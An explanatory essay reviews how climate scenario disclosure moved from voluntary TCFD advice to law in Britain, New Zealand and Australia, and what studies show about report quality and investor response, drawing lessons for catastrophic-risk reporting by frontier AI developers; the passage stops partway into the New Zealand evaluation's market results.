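# What mandated climate scenario disclosure teaches about requiring AI developers to report catastrophic-risk scenarios

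## What scenario analysis is and how it became a legal duty

Climate scenario disclosure means working out how a company would fare in several different climate futures and publishing the result. It began in 2017 as voluntary advice from an international group of business and finance figures. New Zealand passed the first comprehensive law on it in 2021, companies with a premium listing on the London stock market came under a similar rule for financial years starting that year, and Australia followed in 2024. Some governments have since narrowed or softened the duty. This experience is relevant to artificial intelligence because lawmakers have begun to require companies that train the most capable AI models to report on catastrophic risks. Lawmakers could next ask these companies to do what climate law already requires of others, which is to describe several possible futures, some of them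 bad, and explain what would happen in each.

### The method, and its near relatives

Suppose a company runs a port with a container terminal and a coal terminal, and coal brings in a third of its revenue. Its planners describe two versions of 2050. In the first, governments have held warming to 1.5°C through high carbon prices and a rapid end to coal power. The quays are fine, but the coal terminal went idle long before the company expected to pay it off. In the second, climate policy has failed and warming is heading for 3°C. Coal ships still come, but storm surges flood the container yard every few winters, insurers have raised their premiums or left, and grain exports have shrunk because harvests inland keep failing. Without knowing which future will arrive, the planners can see that a new thirty-year loan on the coal terminal looks bad in the first scenario and that rebuilding the quay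 at its present height looks bad in the second.

Scenario analysis means working out what would happen to an organisation, or because of it, in several described futures. A forecast, by contrast, would give a port's planners a single most probable path, such as expected tonnage in 2035, drawn from past and present trade. In sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes only one variable, such as the price of ship fuel, and recalculates. *The Use of Scenario Analysis in Disclosure of Climate-Related Risks and Opportunities* (2017), by the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), draws both distinctions. Most climate disclosure laws copy the TCFD's advice.

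A stress test is a narrower scenario exercise that estimates losses under a severe future, usually one set by a regulator. A banking supervisor might give every bank that lends to ports the same storm and the same jump in the carbon price, then ask each one how much it would lose and whether its capital would cover the loss. In a reverse stress test, the port's board instead picks an outcome the company could not survive, perhaps a six-month closure, and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. This helps when the danger is unfamiliar, because nobody has to think of the right disaster before the exercise begins.

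Royal Dutch Shell brought scenarios into business planning in the early 1970s, and the TCFD built on that tradition. The TCFD said that good scenarios are plausible, distinct from one another, internally consistent, relevant to the company's strategy and finances, and challenging to conventional wisdom. It is hard to make a scenario both plausible and challenging. A scenario that a board accepts without argument has probably not challenged it much, but the guidance also warned against scenarios that overturn current trends without a logical explanation. The TCFD left companies to judge how challenging their scenarios should be.

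### Why a cooler future can be the expensive one

Companies face two kinds of climate risk, physical and transition, and when one rises the other tends to fall. Physical risk is harm from the changed climate itself. The main report of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (2017) divides it into acute risks, such as cyclones and floods, and chronic ones, such as rising seas and lasting heat. Transition risk is the risk of losses from the move away from fossil fuels: carbon prices and other new laws, lawsuits, new technologies that displace old ones, shifts in demand, and damage to reputation.

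Limiting warming therefore reduces a company's exposure to floods but may still ruin the company. Part of the market value of oil, gas and coal companies comes from reserves still in the ground. O'Dwyer and Unerman (2020) explain in *Shifting the focus of sustainability accounting from impacts to risks and dependencies* that if governments restrict the burning of fossil fuels tightly enough, much of those reserves will never be sold, and investors will have to write down these "stranded assets". Lenders are exposed too. O'Dwyer and Unerman cite Bank of England figures from 2019 that put the largest British banks' loans to fossil fuel producers, energy utilities and other emission-intensive sectors at around 70% of their Tier 1 capital, the core capital that absorbs losses. The banks also faced physical risk, since about 10% of British bank mortgage lending was on properties at significant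 risk of flooding.

The two kinds of risk also differ in timing. Transition losses can arrive within a few years of a policy change, while the worst physical damage is decades away, too far off for a five-year plan to cover.

### The task force and what it asked for

The push for disclosure came from finance officials. In April 2015, G20 finance ministers and central bank governors asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, to review how the financial sector could take account of climate change. Mark Carney, then chair of the Board and Governor of the Bank of England, explained the reasoning that September in a speech to the Lloyd's of London insurance market about what he called "the tragedy of the horizon". Emissions cuts take decades to affect warming, but investors judge risk and return over a much shorter period, so markets may begin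 to price the damage only when it is too late to prevent it.

Carney announced the TCFD at the Paris climate conference in December 2015, with Michael Bloomberg as chair. Its 32 members came from banks, insurers, asset managers, pension funds, large industrial companies, accounting and consulting firms, and credit rating agencies. The Board had required in advance that any recommendations be voluntary, cover only material matters (those large enough to influence an investor), and weigh costs against benefits.

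The final report of June 2017 grouped its recommendations under governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Scenario analysis comes under strategy. A company should describe how resilient its strategy is under different climate scenarios, including one in which warming stays at 2°C or lower. The accompanying guidance, in the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures' *Recommended Disclosures*, lists what the company should consider discussing:

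- where climate risks and opportunities may affect its strategy;
- how the strategy might change in response;
- what the effect could be on revenues, costs, assets and liabilities;
- which scenarios and time horizons it considered.

The Task Force wanted all this in the annual financial filing because it expected that the chief financial officer and the audit committee would then review it.

The recommendation's wording leaves companies a lot of discretion. The only temperature it names is a low one, and it calls for scenarios with heavier physical damage only "where relevant to the organization". A company could therefore comply without describing a hot-house scenario, in which climate policy fails and warming reaches about 3°C or more. The recommendation also sets no minimum standard for resilience, so a company could comply by admitting that its strategy was fragile, or claim to have complied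 after writing two vague paragraphs. The TCFD knew that vague reporting was a risk, since its own report lists boilerplate, text so general that it could appear unchanged in another organisation's report, among investors' and lenders' existing complaints about climate reporting.

### From advice to law

New Zealand's Parliament made the recommendations a statutory duty in 2021. The Act covered about 170 organisations and took effect for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2023, according to *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Aotearoa New Zealand Climate Related Disclosure Framework* (Gehricke, Ellis and colleagues, 2026). *Mandatory climate-related disclosures*, a guide from the country's business ministry (MBIE), lists the thresholds. Banks and fund managers had to report if they had more than NZ$1 billion in assets, large insurers if they exceeded a threshold for assets or premiums,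 and listed companies if their shares or quoted debt exceeded NZ$60 million.

In October 2025 the Cabinet agreed to narrow the scope by releasing fund managers and raising the threshold for listed companies to NZ$1 billion. In June 2026 ministers decided to release nine health and life insurers as well. The New Zealand Government's *Commonsense change to insurance reporting* (2026) says about 67 businesses would remain, down from 164 originally. The New Zealand Parliament's *Financial Markets Conduct Amendment Bill* (2026), which would make these changes, was still at the committee of the whole House on 11 September 2026, with a third reading to come. In practice, many companies had already been released, because those due to leave could rely on a "no action" promise from the regulator in the meantime, according to Chapman Tripp's *Climate-related disclosures* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

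Britain started earlier and with a narrower group, requiring premium-listed commercial companies to report against the TCFD recommendations for accounting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2021 (Charnock, 2021, *Scenario Analysis in Corporate Reporting*). The government also said it meant to extend the duty across the economy by 2025 (Charnock, 2021). The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British markets, has since dropped its plan for mandatory climate reporting by listed firms over concerns about cost (Ingham, 2026, *FCA drops plan for mandatory climate risk reporting by listed firms*). These firms will instead "comply or explain", which means they must either report against the British climate standards or publish their reasons for not doing so.

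Australia's disclosure law came late but requires more than earlier rules. Net Zero News' *Australian lawmakers pass mandatory climate risk reporting bill* reports that lawmakers amended the 2024 bill to make companies examine both a high-warming and a low-warming scenario. This closes the gap the TCFD had left. The largest companies began reporting for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2025, a second group joined from 1 July 2026, and a third follows from 1 July 2027. The University of Sydney's *Climate reporting drives firms to build capability and seek external expertise* (2026) reports that more than half of the first group brought in outside experts to prepare. The law is not politically secure. Dynamic Business' *Inside the fight over Australia's climate disclosure rules* describes a proposal from the Coalition, the main centre-right alliance, to wind back parts of it.

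Most of the later adopters work from IFRS S2, a climate disclosure standard that the International Sustainability Standards Board published in June 2023. It builds on the TCFD recommendations, includes scenario analysis, and has no legal force until a country adopts it. By 22 July 2026, 35 jurisdictions had adopted the Board's standards and 11 more planned to, according to S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026). That count includes voluntary adoption, so fewer jurisdictions require companies to use the standards. IAS Plus' *Adoption of IFRS Sustainability Disclosure Standards by jurisdiction* gives 1 January 2026 as the earliest mandatory date for Chile but no mandatory date for Canada, which issued its own version in December 2024.

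Governments both relaxed and expanded disclosure duties in 2026. In June, Brazil replaced its mandatory rule with comply or explain, before the first compulsory reports were due. In July, South Korea widened its planned duty, which from 2028 will cover listed companies with consolidated assets of at least 10 trillion won, down from 30 trillion in the earlier plan. The Korean regulator gave energy prices and the conflict in the Middle East as reasons. New Zealand's standard setter has proposed moving to a local version of IFRS S2, though S&P Global notes that it would not become mandatory until 2033. The European Union and the United States have pulled back further than any of these countries.

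### What the duty was supposed to do

When Bloomberg sent the final report to Carney, he predicted in the covering letter that companies and investors would routinely consider climate change in their decisions, that companies would show more "responsibility and foresight", and that capital would flow more efficiently. New Zealand adopted these three predictions almost word for word as the official goals of its law. The goals and the Financial Stability Board's original request rely on three separate mechanisms, each of which could fail while the others worked.

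One way mandatory disclosure could help is by making managers think further ahead. The Task Force thought that many organisations wrongly saw climate change as a long-term matter with no bearing on present decisions. If a company must publish a scenario analysis, somebody has to carry it out, and senior people have to read it before they sign. On this account, the company benefits from doing the analysis even if no outsider reads the report. That benefit depends on the people who run the company taking part. If a consultant writes the report and the strategy department never sees it, the company meets the duty without anyone thinking further ahead.

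Disclosure can also work through investors. Better information lets them tell fragile companies from sturdy ones, the fragile ones pay more for capital, and their managers respond. This works only if the figures are reliable and comparable, investors use them, and prices move enough for managers to notice. O'Dwyer and Unerman point out that the whole design depends on a belief in market efficiency that other scholars dispute.

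Early evidence on this second mechanism is discouraging. *Are Climate-Related Financial Impact Disclosures Relevant to Equity Markets?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Bjarne Brié, Elizabeth Demers and two co-authors, summarises their study of companies around the world that had voluntarily put a money figure on their climate risks. The average company's estimate was large, at about 5% of its assets, but the figures bore no relation to the company's market value. This result held when the researchers removed the worst entries. They had judged 42% of the figures to be badly supported or otherwise of low quality, and some companies had entered placeholders such as "1" or "100". Investors marked companies down only for physical risks that the companies called imminent and transition risks that they called likely. An enforced standard might produce better figures than these voluntary ones. But if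 investors ignore distant risks even when they have numbers for them, a shortage of data does not fully explain the short horizon that worried Carney.

The last mechanism works through supervisors, the officials who oversee banks and insurers. A bank needs its borrowers' reports to know its own exposure, and supervisors need the banks' reports to see whether many of them have lent against the same assets likely to lose their value. The Financial Stability Board hoped disclosures would supply data that authorities could analyse "at a systemic level". Comparability matters most for this use, because supervisors cannot add up companies' answers if each company chooses its own future. They need a reference scenario, a ready-made future that many organisations use. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, publishes a set of these. New Zealand's official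 goals do not mention this supervisory use.

### Risk to the company, and risk from it

All of this concerns how the climate may affect the company. Reporting on the company's own effect on the climate is a separate and older practice. The TCFD and IFRS S2 both follow what accountants call single materiality, under which a company reports what could affect its own financial performance. Under double materiality, which the European Union's standards follow, a company must also report its effects on people and the environment. For the port, single materiality covers the flooded container yard and the idle coal terminal, and double materiality adds the harm caused by burning the coal.

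The risk a company faces from climate change can be unrelated to how much it emits. O'Dwyer and Unerman observe that a company with no emissions is still exposed to climate change caused by others. Conversely, a heavy emitter with inland premises, short-lived assets and customers who do not mind its emissions could truthfully report that it faces little climate risk.

This gap is central to AI reporting. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Statutes define frontier developers by the computing power used in training and sometimes by revenue. American state laws that use the term "catastrophic risk" define it as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model contributes to mass casualties or to damage above one billion dollars. Most of that harm would fall on people who own no part of the developer,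 while its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. A rule copied unchanged from IFRS S2 would therefore produce reports on how the developer's business would get through a disaster, with very little on whether its models might cause one.

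## Voluntary reports and the British mandate

When the TCFD's recommendations were voluntary, companies readily endorsed them, but few did the scenario analysis. The Task Force monitored what companies published, and the IFRS Foundation, the parent body of the International Sustainability Standards Board, did so later. In their figures for 2022 and 2023, about 82% of the companies examined disclosed something the TCFD had recommended. Only about 11% disclosed how their strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios, and about 2% met all eleven recommendations. A few mandates had already begun by then, so purely voluntary reporting was probably even less complete.

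The situation in Britain was much the same just before its first mandatory reports appeared. Charnock and a University of Manchester team searched 487 recent reports from the FTSE 350, roughly the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. They found substantive scenario disclosures from 39 companies, about one in nine. Many of these companies named their scenarios without explaining why they chose them, and some said they did not use the analysis for business planning or strategy.

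The number of organisations declaring support for the TCFD rose by a third in a year, but the quality of reporting improved by only 9%. These figures are from the TCFD's October 2021 status report, as cited in *Has the UK’s TCFD mandate improved corporate climate reporting?*, an article in the sustainability trade publication edie.

### Was the support cheap talk?

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up or committing to anything. In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), Bingler, Kraus and Leippold asked whether companies' declarations of support for the TCFD were cheap talk. They classified the text of the supporters' disclosures with a language model they called ClimateBERT, to see which subjects the companies wrote about and which they avoided. ClimateBERT is a version of BERT, a model released by Google in 2018 that had already learned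 the general patterns of English. The researchers trained it further on thousands of sentences from climate risk disclosures so that it could recognise which TCFD category a passage belonged to.

The researchers concluded that companies' support for the TCFD was mostly talk. Many companies rearranged existing information to fit the TCFD's headings, and favoured the categories that called for the least material information. The researchers recommended making reporting compulsory.

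A larger follow-up examined how precisely companies wrote as well as what they wrote about. In *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) ran the model over 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World index, which tracks larger listed companies in developed countries. They measured cheap talk by comparing precise with imprecise statements. For example, a promise to halve a factory's emissions by 2030 is precise, while a commitment to a sustainable future is imprecise. In the conference version, *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives* (2024), they reported that only targeted engagement, in which investors press a particular company about its climate plans, was associated with less cheap talk. Investors may have picked companies that were already willing to be specific, so the engagement need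 not have caused the difference.

The method also has limits that matter for scenario analysis in particular. A classifier scores wording, but a company can write precisely about a plan it will never carry out, or vaguely because it does not know how 3°C of warming would affect its suppliers. Nor can a reader tell from the text of a report whether anyone in the strategy department read the analysis.

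### What happened inside the companies

Interviews are better evidence for that. Between June and August 2021, Charnock's team spoke to 44 people at 16 British companies that had done or were starting climate scenario analysis. Only one company took what the researchers called a "tick box" approach, doing the minimum for disclosure and leaving most of the work to consultants. Other interviewees thought box-ticking would cost as much as doing the analysis properly. But the 16 companies were relatively early and keen adopters, and several interviewees expected more box-ticking from companies that waited until the law forced them to act.

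Most teams used their results to manage particular risks. A retailer could show that better-defended buildings would cut its insurance bill, and a utility built a template that made site managers consider how conditions at their location might change. Changes to strategy were rarer. In four interviews, the team described discussing a move away from carbon-intensive sectors. Companies that had repeated the exercise tended to get more from it, because in the first round they had mainly learned whom to involve and what data they lacked.

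Having to publish the results had mixed effects on the analysis. One interviewee at a communications company had used the sign-off process to get divisions to agree, in writing, which climate effects would hurt them most. Supporters of disclosure had hoped for this management benefit. However, all three teams that tried to publish financial impacts under different scenarios met resistance from their chief financial officers. The officers often objected that the damaging scenario looked unlikely, although a scenario is not a forecast. An interviewee at a utility said that the finance chief would not contemplate telling investors "We're all doomed" in an annual report.

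Another interviewee thought the duty to disclose could also damage the internal analysis, by discouraging divisions from raising their worst cases. The same interviewee said that with no mandated scenarios, "you can essentially pick what you want". Several companies left out the high-warming scenario, typically because they considered it too catastrophic to be worth analysing. Others found that scenario the best way to get colleagues to imagine physical damage. A sample of sixteen companies is too small to establish how common any of this is, but the incentive to soften a published worst case would exist at almost any listed company.

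### Two British duties

Britain has two overlapping climate disclosure duties. One is a Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) listing rule, which works on a "comply or explain" basis. The other is in the Companies Act and also covers large private companies and companies on AIM, London's market for smaller and growing businesses.

| | FCA listing rule | Companies Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Premium-listed commercial companies, then standard-listed ones | Traded companies, banks, insurers and AIM companies with more than 500 employees; private companies and partnerships with more than 500 employees and turnover above £500 million |
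| Accounting periods starting from | 1 January 2021 (premium) or 1 January 2022 (standard) | 6 April 2022 |
| Leaving out scenario analysis | Allowed, with reasons, planned steps and a timetable | Allowed only if directors reasonably believe readers do not need it to understand the business, and explain why |
| Where the disclosure goes | Annual report, or another document that the annual report identifies | Annual report only |

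The listing rule gave companies the most leeway on scenario analysis. The FCA's *Review of TCFD-aligned disclosures by premium listed commercial companies* (2022) explains that the regulator would ordinarily expect companies to comply with seven of the eleven recommended disclosures. Those seven cover governance, risk management, and the first two items under strategy. The FCA left out scenario analysis, the third item under strategy, because it expected some companies to need time to build up their data and modelling.

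The Companies Act is stricter about whether a company does the analysis, though it requires little detail. Companies must analyse the resilience of their business model and strategy, "taking into consideration different climate-related scenarios", but the Act does not specify a temperature for those scenarios. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees company reporting, accepts an analysis without numbers, but not a bare statement that the company has done one.

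Enforcement is mild. According to the edie article, the government's mandate covers about 1,300 organisations, and fines for non-compliance range from £2,500 to £50,000. For a company with a turnover of £500 million, the maximum fine is 0.01% of annual sales. The FRC mostly deals with companies on a voluntary basis and rarely uses its formal powers.

### What the first compulsory reports contained

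The FCA began its review by counting how many of 171 premium-listed companies with financial years ending in December 2021 said they had met each of the eleven recommendations. Nearly all (98%) said they had met the recommendation on the board's oversight of climate risk, while 76% said they had met the one on scenario analysis, the lowest share for any recommendation.

The regulator then read the reports of 31 of these companies more closely, choosing large, medium and small ones across 11 sectors. About two thirds gave the outcome of at least a qualitative scenario analysis for 2021, up from less than a third for 2020, when reporting was voluntary. This increase is the best evidence that the British rule changed what companies published. But the sample is small, it has no comparison group of companies outside the rule, and investors were pressing for the same information at the time. One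 of Charnock's interviewees said that about four of their company's largest investors, who together held 20–30% of it, had written to ask for scenario analysis.

Companies overstated their compliance more on management's role than on scenario analysis. Of the 171 companies, 98% claimed to have described management's role in handling climate risk, but the FCA judged that only about half of the 31 had done so even partially in line with the guidance. The claims about scenario analysis roughly matched what the regulator found, probably because it is harder to fake a comparison of two scenarios than to exaggerate what a description of committees covers.

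Whether a company did the analysis also depended on how serious a risk it already believed climate change to be. Companies that counted climate change among their principal risks typically ran some form of scenario analysis, while those that called it an emerging risk, or not a significant one, did not. This is partly circular, because scenario analysis is supposed to help a company find out whether climate change is a serious risk. A rule that lets companies skip the analysis when they expect no problem will miss the companies that are wrong to expect none.

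The FRC's *TCFD disclosures and climate in the financial statements* (2022) covered 25 premium-listed companies, mostly larger ones in sectors exposed to climate change, so its results are probably better than those for the market as a whole. Twenty-two companies described how resilient their strategy was under different scenarios, and seven quantified that resilience. The other three provided no scenario analysis. Although the TCFD's wording allowed more one-sided reports, 22 companies used a scenario with warming of 2°C or lower, and 21 also used a hot-house scenario.

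The reports were much weaker on what companies did with the results. Seventeen companies indicated that scenarios informed their strategy and financial planning, but the FRC often could not tell how. It also found that some companies discussed climate change at length in the narrative part of the annual report but gave only generic explanations of its effect on the accounts. For example, a port company might say that its coal terminal could close by 2035 in one scenario, while its accounts spread the cost of the terminal over the years to 2050. An investor would want to know which date the managers believe.

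The FRC's *Climate-related Financial Disclosures by AIM and Large Private Companies*, published three years later in January 2025, examined 20 annual reports for years ending between August and December 2023. Several companies gave no scenario analysis, although the Companies Act required one and none of the 20 had used the Act's exemption. Almost all the analyses provided were qualitative, and many left out details about the company or the scenario that a reader would need. So a stricter legal duty did not by itself produce better reports, though these were mostly first attempts by companies with less practice than the listed ones.

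### Good and bad examples

One company in the 2025 review said it had not analysed different scenarios because external scenario information was not readily available. The FRC replied that suitable information was generally accessible and that other companies had used it. Another company took its climate disclosures from its overseas parent with little adaptation, and also reported the parent's performance indicators. Among the listed companies, the FRC found blanket statements that a diversified portfolio protected the business from climate change, without evidence that one location could make up for losses at another. The TCFD had feared this kind of boilerplate, which almost any large company could publish.

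Unilever's 2021 annual report was among the better examples. It estimated how carbon taxes and the cost of removing carbon could affect profit between 2030 and 2050 in a 1.5°C scenario, and it set out the main assumptions, so a reader who thinks the carbon price is too low can see which figure to dispute. The regulator also singled out bp for giving its assumptions by scenario and business area. The regulator selected these examples for how they presented information and did not check the underlying figures.

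The FRC's good examples from 2025 show how low its standard could be. Impellam, a recruitment group, used three scenarios (orderly, disorderly and hot-house), drew on data from the NGFS and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and scored each risk across scenarios and time periods. It concluded that it was "not exposed to any material climate change risks in the short to medium-term". That is believable for a company that supplies staff, but its reasoning about the longer term is weaker. It argued that its own net zero strategy could mitigate long-term climate risks, but cutting one recruitment company's emissions does almost nothing to reduce the floods and heat it will face. The regulator praised Impellam for giving details of its scenarios and summarising the effect of each risk under all three, neither of which requires sound reasoning.

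### What is replacing the listing rule

In 2022 the FCA said it would consult on making disclosure mandatory for listed companies once Britain had adopted international standards. It opened the consultation in January 2026, and in February the Department for Business and Trade published the UK Sustainability Reporting Standards, including UK SRS S2, which covers climate.

The FCA dropped its plan for a mandate in September. Seers (2026) reports that firms had objected over competitiveness as well as cost (*UK regulator abandons mandatory climate disclosures for listed companies*). The FCA's *UK Listing Rules (Sustainability Reporting Standards Disclosure) Instrument 2026* (2026) comes into force on 1 January 2027. According to the FCA's *Sustainability reporting requirements*, listed companies will then have to comply with both the climate standard and UK SRS S1, which sets general requirements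 for sustainability reporting, or explain why they haven't.

Wright (2026), in *FCA moves to 'comply or explain' approach for UK sustainability reporting*, calls the move a significant change. It is a significant change from the January proposal, but listed companies have reported on a comply-or-explain basis since 2021. They will now report against a newer standard, and can still explain why they have not complied. Many of them also have a duty under the Companies Act, which is harder to avoid. The law firm CMS, in *UK Government Publishes Final Sustainability Reporting Standards*, expects that companies reporting under UK SRS S2 should not have to duplicate their disclosures to meet existing climate duties.

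### Do investors respond?

Disclosure was supposed to work partly through the stock market, with investors marking down fragile companies. Two studies test parts of this idea, both using companies that reported voluntarily. (New Zealand's evaluators have since looked at share liquidity and investment funds under a compulsory regime.)

One study, by Brié, Demers and their co-authors, found that companies' own estimates of their climate risks bore no relation to market value. They report in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post that the same was true of estimated gains from climate opportunities, which averaged about 15.5% of a year's sales. On average, they also found no link with the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share, which tends to narrow when investors have better information. In several subsets of European companies, the estimates were associated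 with both company value and bid-ask spreads, perhaps because European investors care more about the low-carbon transition.

The University of Melbourne study instead examined whether doing scenario analysis matters, and whether it matters how a company uses the results. Potter and three co-authors studied American companies that reported between 2018 and 2022 to CDP, an organisation that collects and scores companies' climate disclosures. *Beyond Disclosure*, Potter's summary of the work, reports that companies that did scenario analysis had higher valuations, and that the difference was larger where they used the analysis to inform strategy. Investors also tended to favour quantitative methods, but only at companies with the capability to use them properly. *Beyond Disclosure* gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

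Potter reads the result as investors rewarding companies that take climate risk seriously. Another possible explanation is that well-run companies both plan further ahead and trade at higher valuations, whatever they tell CDP. The companies themselves are also the source of the claim that the analysis informs strategy, and they have a reason to make it because CDP scores their answers. To show that the analysis raised valuations, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar companies, only some of which had to do the analysis for reasons outside their control.

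The two studies are compatible, because investors might treat scenario analysis as a sign of competent management and still ignore the financial figures it produces.

### What the market's silence means

The study by Brié, Demers and their co-authors found that companies that reported larger climate opportunities went on to earn more green revenue, particularly in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, though share prices mostly did not reflect the figures. At least some of the figures were therefore informative, which gives a reason to doubt that investors ignored them for lack of useful information. The researchers did not run an equivalent check on the risk figures, which would be harder because many of the predicted losses are decades away.

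Another possibility is that share prices already included the information. Investors can look up where a company's ports are and how much coal it handles without its climate report. But if they had already marked companies down for these risks, companies with larger risk figures should have had lower values, and on average they did not. This is fairly good evidence against the explanation, though not conclusive, because a statistical model that controls for a company's industry can absorb much of what investors already know.

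Investors might also have distrusted the figures, many of which were poor. That cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the worst figures made no difference and investors did respond to some risks that companies called imminent or likely.

That pattern fits ordinary discounting best. At a discount rate of 8% a year, a loss thirty years away counts for about a tenth of its size today. If a company expects to lose 5% of its assets in the 2050s, that would therefore reduce its value now by only about 0.5% of assets, and by less if the loss is uncertain. An effect that small would be hard to detect in share prices even if investors read every report and believed it.

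Brié, Demers and their co-authors conclude in the CLS Blue Sky Blog post that mandatory reporting of financial impacts may not be the most effective way to redirect capital. The stock market results do not show whether scenario analysis helps managers. A company whose analysis leads it to move a planned warehouse off a flood plain could save a good deal of money in 2045 with no visible effect on its share price today.

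## New Zealand: the first comprehensive mandate and its evaluation

New Zealand's law gave companies less discretion than Britain's. From 2023, it required roughly 170 organisations to consider specified climate scenarios. There is also better evidence of how it has worked, because a university team questioned companies before and after it took effect, and the regulator has read dozens of the reports each year.

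### What each organisation had to do

New Zealand's reporting standard-setter, the External Reporting Board (XRB), wrote the Aotearoa New Zealand Climate Standards. The standards keep the TCFD's structure but require at least three scenarios: one with 1.5°C of warming, one with 3°C or more, and a third that the organisation chooses. Several British companies left out the hot-house scenario because their managers found it too catastrophic, which the New Zealand standards don't allow.

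The organisation must also explain its method. In its first annual review, published in December 2024, the Financial Markets Authority (FMA), which enforces the regime, said that organisations should describe how they built their scenarios and used them to look for risks and test their strategy. Each scenario needs a short narrative of events that lead from one to the next over time, along with the assumptions behind it. The organisation must keep records to support its statement, but the law requires independent assurance only for greenhouse gas emissions figures, so no outside assurer has to check the scenario analysis.

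The law also does not require anyone to act on the results. The FMA's 2025 review described the regime as "mandatory disclosure, not mandatory action". An organisation does not have to cut its emissions, become more resilient or have a transition plan. If a port company's analysis showed that its coal terminal would stand idle by 2035 in one scenario, the company could report this, say that it had no plans to respond, and still comply in full.

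### How the Otago team judged the law

Gehricke and colleagues, a team led from the University of Otago with help from the University of Zurich, evaluated the law against its three official goals. They worked from mid-2023 to the end of 2025 and published their report in July 2026. Their evidence came from four sources:

- surveys of 70 organisations in late 2023 and 48 in 2025;
- interviews with 20 organisations in 2023 and 18 in 2025, most of them companies and each lasting about an hour;
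- more than 700 climate disclosures for the financial years 2015 to 2024;
- the shareholdings of 673 New Zealand investment funds between 2015 and 2025.

The XRB wrote the standards and also initiated and helped pay for their evaluation. Its staff helped recruit interviewees and survey respondents. The published report contains many unflattering results, but its executive summary tends to present mixed results favourably.

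Respondents were probably friendlier to climate reporting than average. About two thirds of the organisations in each survey had signed a climate initiative. The researchers recruited through emails, LinkedIn and their own contacts, and people who thought climate reporting was a waste of money had little reason to reply. While the second survey was open, the government announced that it would release many organisations from the duty, and some of these told the researchers that this made them reluctant to take part. Almost all respondents were managers. Two people in 2023 and nobody in 2025 answered from a governance position, such as a board seat, although the effect on boards is one of the evaluation's main claims.

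### Longer reports

To measure the disclosures, the researchers turned the climate standards into 58 yes/no questions. They used one language model to find the paragraphs relevant to each question and a second, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to answer it with reasons and page references. The system gave the right answer 91% of the time on reports that the researchers had marked by hand and set aside for testing.

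The system produced two scores. The disclosure index is roughly the share of the 58 requirements that a report meets. The information richness score is the average number of relevant paragraphs per requirement. Both scores adjust for the models' confidence.

Both scores had been rising for years and then jumped when reporting became compulsory. Average richness in 2023 was more than ten times its 2020 level. The jump appeared in every type of organisation and every section of the standards. Risk management, which organisations had written least about before the government announced the mandate, was the second most discussed subject by 2023. The evaluation had no comparison group of companies outside the law, but the size and timing of the jump are hard to explain otherwise. The compulsory reports covered most of what the standards required, whereas voluntary support for the TCFD had produced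 mostly empty statements.

These scores show much less clearly whether the reports also became better. Richness counts paragraphs, so a company could raise its score by adding boilerplate about flooding. The disclosure index records only whether a report covers a point at all. Just two of its 58 questions directly concern scenario analysis. They cover whether the organisation explains how it did the analysis and whether it explains how it analysed the three required scenarios. The index could therefore give the same score to a scenario that alarmed the board and one copied from a sector guide.

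### What changed inside the organisations

The researchers asked survey respondents to rate how much the framework had affected internal decisions and strategy on climate change, from 0 (no impact) to 10 (significant impact). The average answer was 5.2 in 2023 and 5.3 in 2025. Only organisations that already reported voluntarily could answer in 2023, while all reporting organisations could in 2025, so the similar averages do not show that the effect held steady.

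The 2025 answers about particular activities are more revealing:

| Area | Average impact in 2025 (0–10) |
|---|---|
| Disclosure practices and transparency | 6.7 |
| Bringing climate into planning, lending, investment and risk decisions | 5.2 |
| Projects to cut carbon | 4.6 |
| Work with stakeholders | 4.5 |
| Products and services | 3.8 |
| Adaptation and resilience, such as better infrastructure | 3.7 |
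| More sustainable business practices | 3.7 |

Managers reported the largest effect on disclosure itself and the smallest on physical preparations and everyday business practice. Many of them were rating work they were responsible for, so their ratings are more likely to be too high than too low.

Other survey results, which are not in the executive summary, suggest movement away from the law's goal of making climate change a routine part of business decisions. Respondents rated how important climate change would be to their decisions over the next five years, and the average fell from 4.7 out of 5 in 2023 to 3.9 in 2025. Ratings for physical and transition risk also fell, while the rating for ordinary financial risk hardly changed. Different organisations answered in the two years, and the economy and the government's attitude had both changed, so the mandate may not have caused the decline,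 but it evidently did not prevent it. By 2025 respondents also rated scenario analysis the least important part of the standards, at 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the list of climate risks and opportunities that the analysis is supposed to help produce.

In 2025, 74% of the organisations that had reported voluntarily before the law said they had built climate risks and opportunities into their overall strategy, against 48% of those that started because of it. The gap was wider for pay, which is harder to exaggerate. Eight of 19 early reporters had included climate measures in their pay policies, but only one of 25 later reporters had. The later reporters may catch up, since they had completed only a round or two of reporting. But the early reporters may have reported because they already cared about climate risks, in which case requiring the others to report won't make them care.

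The interviews help to explain these numbers. Boards were seeing climate risks more often, departments were working together, and several organisations thought more about the long term because of the scenario work, though they found the work hard. One interviewee said the process had "set us up for strong conversations to reallocate capital". By 2025 some organisations were using the disclosures to support the internal business case for climate projects. But Gehricke and colleagues also heard, particularly in 2025, that disclosures were separate from corporate strategy and financial planning. Many organisations could not work out what a global or national scenario meant for their own business. Those with fewer resources tended to concentrate on compliance.

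This is the closest we have to a direct answer on whether the disclosure duty changed how companies manage risk. The duty gave people inside companies a reason to raise climate risk and a meeting at which to do so, but many companies continued to make spending decisions separately.

### Share trading, ratings and emissions

The team also tested whether companies with better disclosure scores did better the following year. One outcome was liquidity, or how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price. They used a standard measure of illiquidity, each day's price change divided by the volume traded.

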